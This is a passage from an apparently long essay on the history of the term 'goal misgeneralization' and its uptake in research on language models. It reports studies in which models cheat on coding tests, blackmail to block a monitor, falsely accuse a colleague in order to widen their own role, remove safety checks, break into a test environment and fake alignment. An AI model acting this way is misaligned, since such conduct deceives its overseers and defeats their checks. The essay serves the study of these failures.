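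Nothing in her talk suggests that any of this came to her through the founding papers. She dates her work on alignment to 2015 and mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the Go program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as influences. But she credits the software example to Rohin Shah, who had worked with her at Berkeley before leading DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization.

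### Other reasons for growing interest

The founding papers had little time to influence anyone before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, 18 months after the first preprint and less than two months after DeepMind's paper. The known responses from outside the two groups in those 18 months include a sentence in the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues and perhaps Pope's reading group. That is not much, but 18 months is a short time to start and publish new research. Any growth in interest after ChatGPT's release has several possible causes.

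Of the possible explanations, rapid progress in AI has the most direct support. The *International AI Safety Report* says that concerns about loss of control have recently become prominent partly because researchers believe highly capable systems could arrive sooner than they had thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that recent capability gains have revived old concerns. Progress changed the concerns too. Dragan recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it didn't know that people would mind. Language models do know such things, so she now worries that they will know what people want without pursuing it.

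Observed misbehavior is another likely cause. Both international reports quote an early chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and describe experiments in which language models deceived people or undermined oversight. These examples need less interpretation than a game character running past a coin, and they involve the kind of system companies were selling. They do not show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, which may be why the reports still use the coin example to show it.

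Public warnings are harder to assess. In 2023 many AI researchers signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that named extinction as a risk from AI. Bengio and his co-authors cite it along with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, which they take to suggest that many machine learning researchers see a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from building superintelligence. Concern had clearly spread well beyond alignment specialists by then. But a respondent could give that answer because of misuse, an arms race or a misaligned goal, and the survey figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Researchers also disagreed. Dragan contrasted Bengio's warnings with the view of Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, that such worries are science fiction.

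Funding could increase the number of papers without changing anyone's mind. The AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy supported the work of Langosco and colleagues, and the Long Term Future Fund, which also makes grants to reduce AI risk, supported Lee Sharkey. The German Research Foundation also funded Sharkey, so not all the support came from people worried about AI. Grants like these let researchers who already care about misalignment spend more time on it, and they may also draw in people from neighboring fields who need a position, but it is hard to tell these effects apart from a publication record.

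## What became of the idea in research on language models?

An experimenter could learn what goal a CoinRun agent had by moving the coin and watching where the agent went. Language models are harder to test this way because nobody writes down a chatbot's intended goal as a single rule, its reward in training comes from many people's judgments, and every prompt gives it a different task.

*Goal Misgeneralization* set three conditions for an example. The model must behave badly in a new situation and visibly keep its capabilities there. It must also perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it. Language models usually meet the second condition easily, since they write fluently about nearly anything, but the third is harder to meet. Gopher met it by asking a question before doing any arithmetic, but most of a chatbot's bad answers fit no such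 pattern. DeepMind's attempt to get an example from a model that summarized news failed on this condition, because the model's behavior was merely odd.

### A wrong goal or a wrong reward?

InstructGPT's advice on robbing a grocery store may not have been a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained the model mostly on innocent questions, for which informative answers were also harmless. "Give an informative answer" would then have been a proxy goal, much like reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice.

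The right label depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to the advice. If so, the feedback was correct and the answer is a case of goal misgeneralization. If they would have preferred the advice, the reward was wrong and the answer is specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another. That doesn't settle it, because the average reward could have favored refusal even if many individual ratings did not. Shah and colleagues therefore listed InstructGPT only as a "possible example".

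They expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated. To classify one, someone would have to collect and analyze the ratings that people gave in training, then work out how the same people would have rated answers the model never produced. In CoinRun, by contrast, anyone can read the reward in the game's code. Developers also have little practical reason to settle which label is right, because in either case they can have raters compare refusals with harmful answers and tell them which to prefer.

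### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known recent experiments on how language models become misaligned. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for programming help, with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. ICML accepted the paper in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of it in January 2026.

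Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect did not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then tested each copy on 44 questions from the original study and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

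Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too made the model broadly misaligned, although the reward is a single number per answer and carries much less information than a written example. They suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. They propose that a model learns many personas, or characters, from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona who would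 give such advice, along with that persona's other traits.

This explanation resembles the one for the coin. Both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a villain" fit the training examples, and the learning process favors the second. The evidence is also similar to that from the maze experiments, where researchers redirected an agent by changing its internal representation of the cheese. But a persona is not quite a goal, because the villain in these experiments recommends crimes in one answer and insults people in another without working toward any particular result. The villain also doesn't appear every time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models narrowly fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data made 1,344 attempts each and gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of them, respectively.

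Emergent misalignment also fails the original definition's requirement of correct feedback, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on bad answers. It could count as goal misgeneralization if the intended goal were to give bad advice about cars and nothing else, since the feedback would then be correct and the model would have generalized too far, but no developer would have that goal.

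Wang and colleagues drew something like the distinction between lost skills and wrong goals. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, it sometimes began to give harmful replies after five to ten training steps, but it was also becoming incoherent. Among models that remained coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The team concluded that this was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. Researchers familiar with the CoinRun work might have called it capability misgeneralization.

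### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, is a more realistic starting point, because companies train their models on programming tasks with imperfect automatic checks. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on such tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The instructions hinted at both tricks, and models that started using them cheated almost every time by the end of training.

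The researchers then tested for misbehavior in other situations. In one test, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking financial rules, which would lead its employer to expand the AI's role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

Adding an instruction during training, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", prevented most of this misalignment. Models trained with such an instruction still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with or without the instruction, so what the models learned depended on whether cheating was presented as acceptable. This gives some support to the idea, which Starace explored in BabyAI, that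 language can resolve ambiguity in a reward. The support is limited because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of reward hacking in advance. Before the programming tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but these statements were a poor guide to how it would generalize. After it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

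How broad the effect is seems to depend on the model and the test. The cheating models that Wang and colleagues examined scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. But they were more likely than honest ones to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task.

These experiments combine two problems that the founding papers treated separately. The reward wrongly counted passing a test by cheating as success, so the cheating is specification gaming. Training never rewarded blackmail, so the spread from cheating to blackmail is a failure of generalization. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) also studies a flawed reward whose effects spread. Its models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and extended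 it to other kinds of task.

### Agents that lose track of an instruction

Research on goal drift concerns goals that come from a prompt. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent might have instructions to minimize carbon emissions, for example, but face pressure from news stories and emails to make more money. The drift score is how far this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in these stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

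When the instruction was simply to minimize emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the instruction was to maximize profits and the pressure was to care about emissions, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding to the instruction that the assigned goal was the "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both cases.

A second experiment, which resembles the keys and chests, tested whether an agent would go on treating a means as an end. The agent first had to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to reducing emissions, which was its real purpose. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already had. These models are now old, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test on newer ones because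 it was too easy.

The cause appears to differ from the one in the maze. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier messages with meaningless text, the agents drifted more as the amount of text grew. This suggests that they were partly copying the pattern of their own past replies. The keys agent had learned its preference in training, whereas these agents were told the correct goal and failed to stick to it. Arike and colleagues explicitly left the study of goals learned in training to later research.

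### Descent and resemblance

The resemblances do not show that these researchers got their questions from the coin experiment. The table lists their experiments alongside a paper that clearly built on the coin experiment.

| Work | Source of the unwanted behavior | Connection to the founding papers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training on wrong answers | Cites neither |
| Jose and Stastny | A reward that the model could cheat | Does not discuss goal misgeneralization among related work |
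| Arike and colleagues | Pressure and habit after a correct instruction | Cites neither |
| *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* | Training questions whose correct answer was always A | Cites Langosco and colleagues and compares its result to the coin |

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) calls its experiment a "language-model instance" of goal misgeneralization. The correct answer to every training question was labeled A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of content. This is the closest equivalent of a coin that is always at the end of the level. But choosing the first option takes no skill, so the answers alone can't show that the model kept a capability. It therefore matters whether the model still reasons its way to the right answer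 before choosing A, and the paper also measures how much the reasoning and answers diverge.

Emergent misalignment has a different origin. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, and later researchers mostly extended it to new training methods or proposed explanations. Still, the insecure code came from a dataset that Evan Hubinger, who advised the coin experimenters, had built with colleagues for a 2024 study of deceptive models. Wang and colleagues also thank Hubinger for feedback. Arike and colleagues cite Dennett's intentional stance, *Agents and Devices* and Hubinger's paper on learned optimization, all of which had influenced the original group. The two lines of research therefore share influences, but one need not have come from the other.

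Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann had relied on the founding papers more than most, so their choice of newer evidence is informative. In the March 2025 revision of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, they added what they call "more direct empirical observations" of the properties they had hypothesized in 2022:

- OpenAI's o1 model broke into its own test environment to get hidden information.
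- Training on human feedback made language models better at persuading people that false answers were correct.
- Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pretended to be aligned without a prompt that pushed them to pursue a goal at all costs.
- Fine-tuning on insecure code produced broad misalignment.

When Ngo, Chan and Mindermann updated "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", they added new findings on pretended alignment and moved an early experiment, in which GPT-4 recognized news articles from after its training, to an appendix. Their section on goal misgeneralization still has only two examples, the keys and chests and InstructGPT, though they warn that the update is not comprehensive, so they may not have looked for more. By 2025 they could support their claims about cheating and deception with observations of commercial models, but their claim that models can learn wrong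 goals under correct rewards still depended on a toy game and a disputed case.

Language models probably gave mainstream researchers a separate route to questions about misalignment. Someone who works on fine-tuning can reproduce the malicious answers that an ordinary chatbot gives after training on insecure code, without first deciding whether a policy has goals. Khalifa and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the chip company NVIDIA, introduce reward hacking as "a form of misalignment" in the first sentence of their abstract. Wang and colleagues open theirs by describing generalization from training to deployment as an important problem in AI safety, which is close to the view the original group had hoped robustness researchers would adopt.

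This line of research is not wholly independent of the alignment community, because many of the people who started it were already working on safety. Some later researchers have also tried to make emergent misalignment seem less strange. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* uses the similarity of a model's internal representations to test whether the spread of bad behavior could have been expected from the original model. If so, researchers could come to see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, as many readers did with the CoinRun result.

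### The term in 2026

Researchers still use the term "goal misgeneralization", though papers on language models often use it to relate a new result to older ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites both 2022 papers and keeps their distinction, describing agents that retain their capabilities but pursue the wrong objective. It groups this failure with emergent misalignment and the loss of safeguards after harmless fine-tuning, under the heading "Unintended Misgeneralization". *Privacy Collapse* (2026), on fine-tuning that damages a model's handling of private information, cites DeepMind's paper, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) cites the one by Langosco and colleagues.

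*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, uses the term less consistently. It discusses goal misgeneralization and specification gaming in one section and cites the same source for both. Its main example is feedback that rewards an answer for appearing correct, which is a flaw in the reward. It also points out that over a long task, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices, which would apply to either problem.

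The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between two causes, goal misgeneralization and badly specified goals. It illustrates the first with the coin game and the second with AI systems that learned from feedback to convince human evaluators without becoming more accurate.

Philosophers have also taken up the term. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the keys and chests example in examining whether misaligned systems would pursue their goals to catastrophic lengths. It describes the agent as having acquired a goal of collecting keys in addition to the goal of opening chests. The paper also points out that a system would count as misaligned if it placed even slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.
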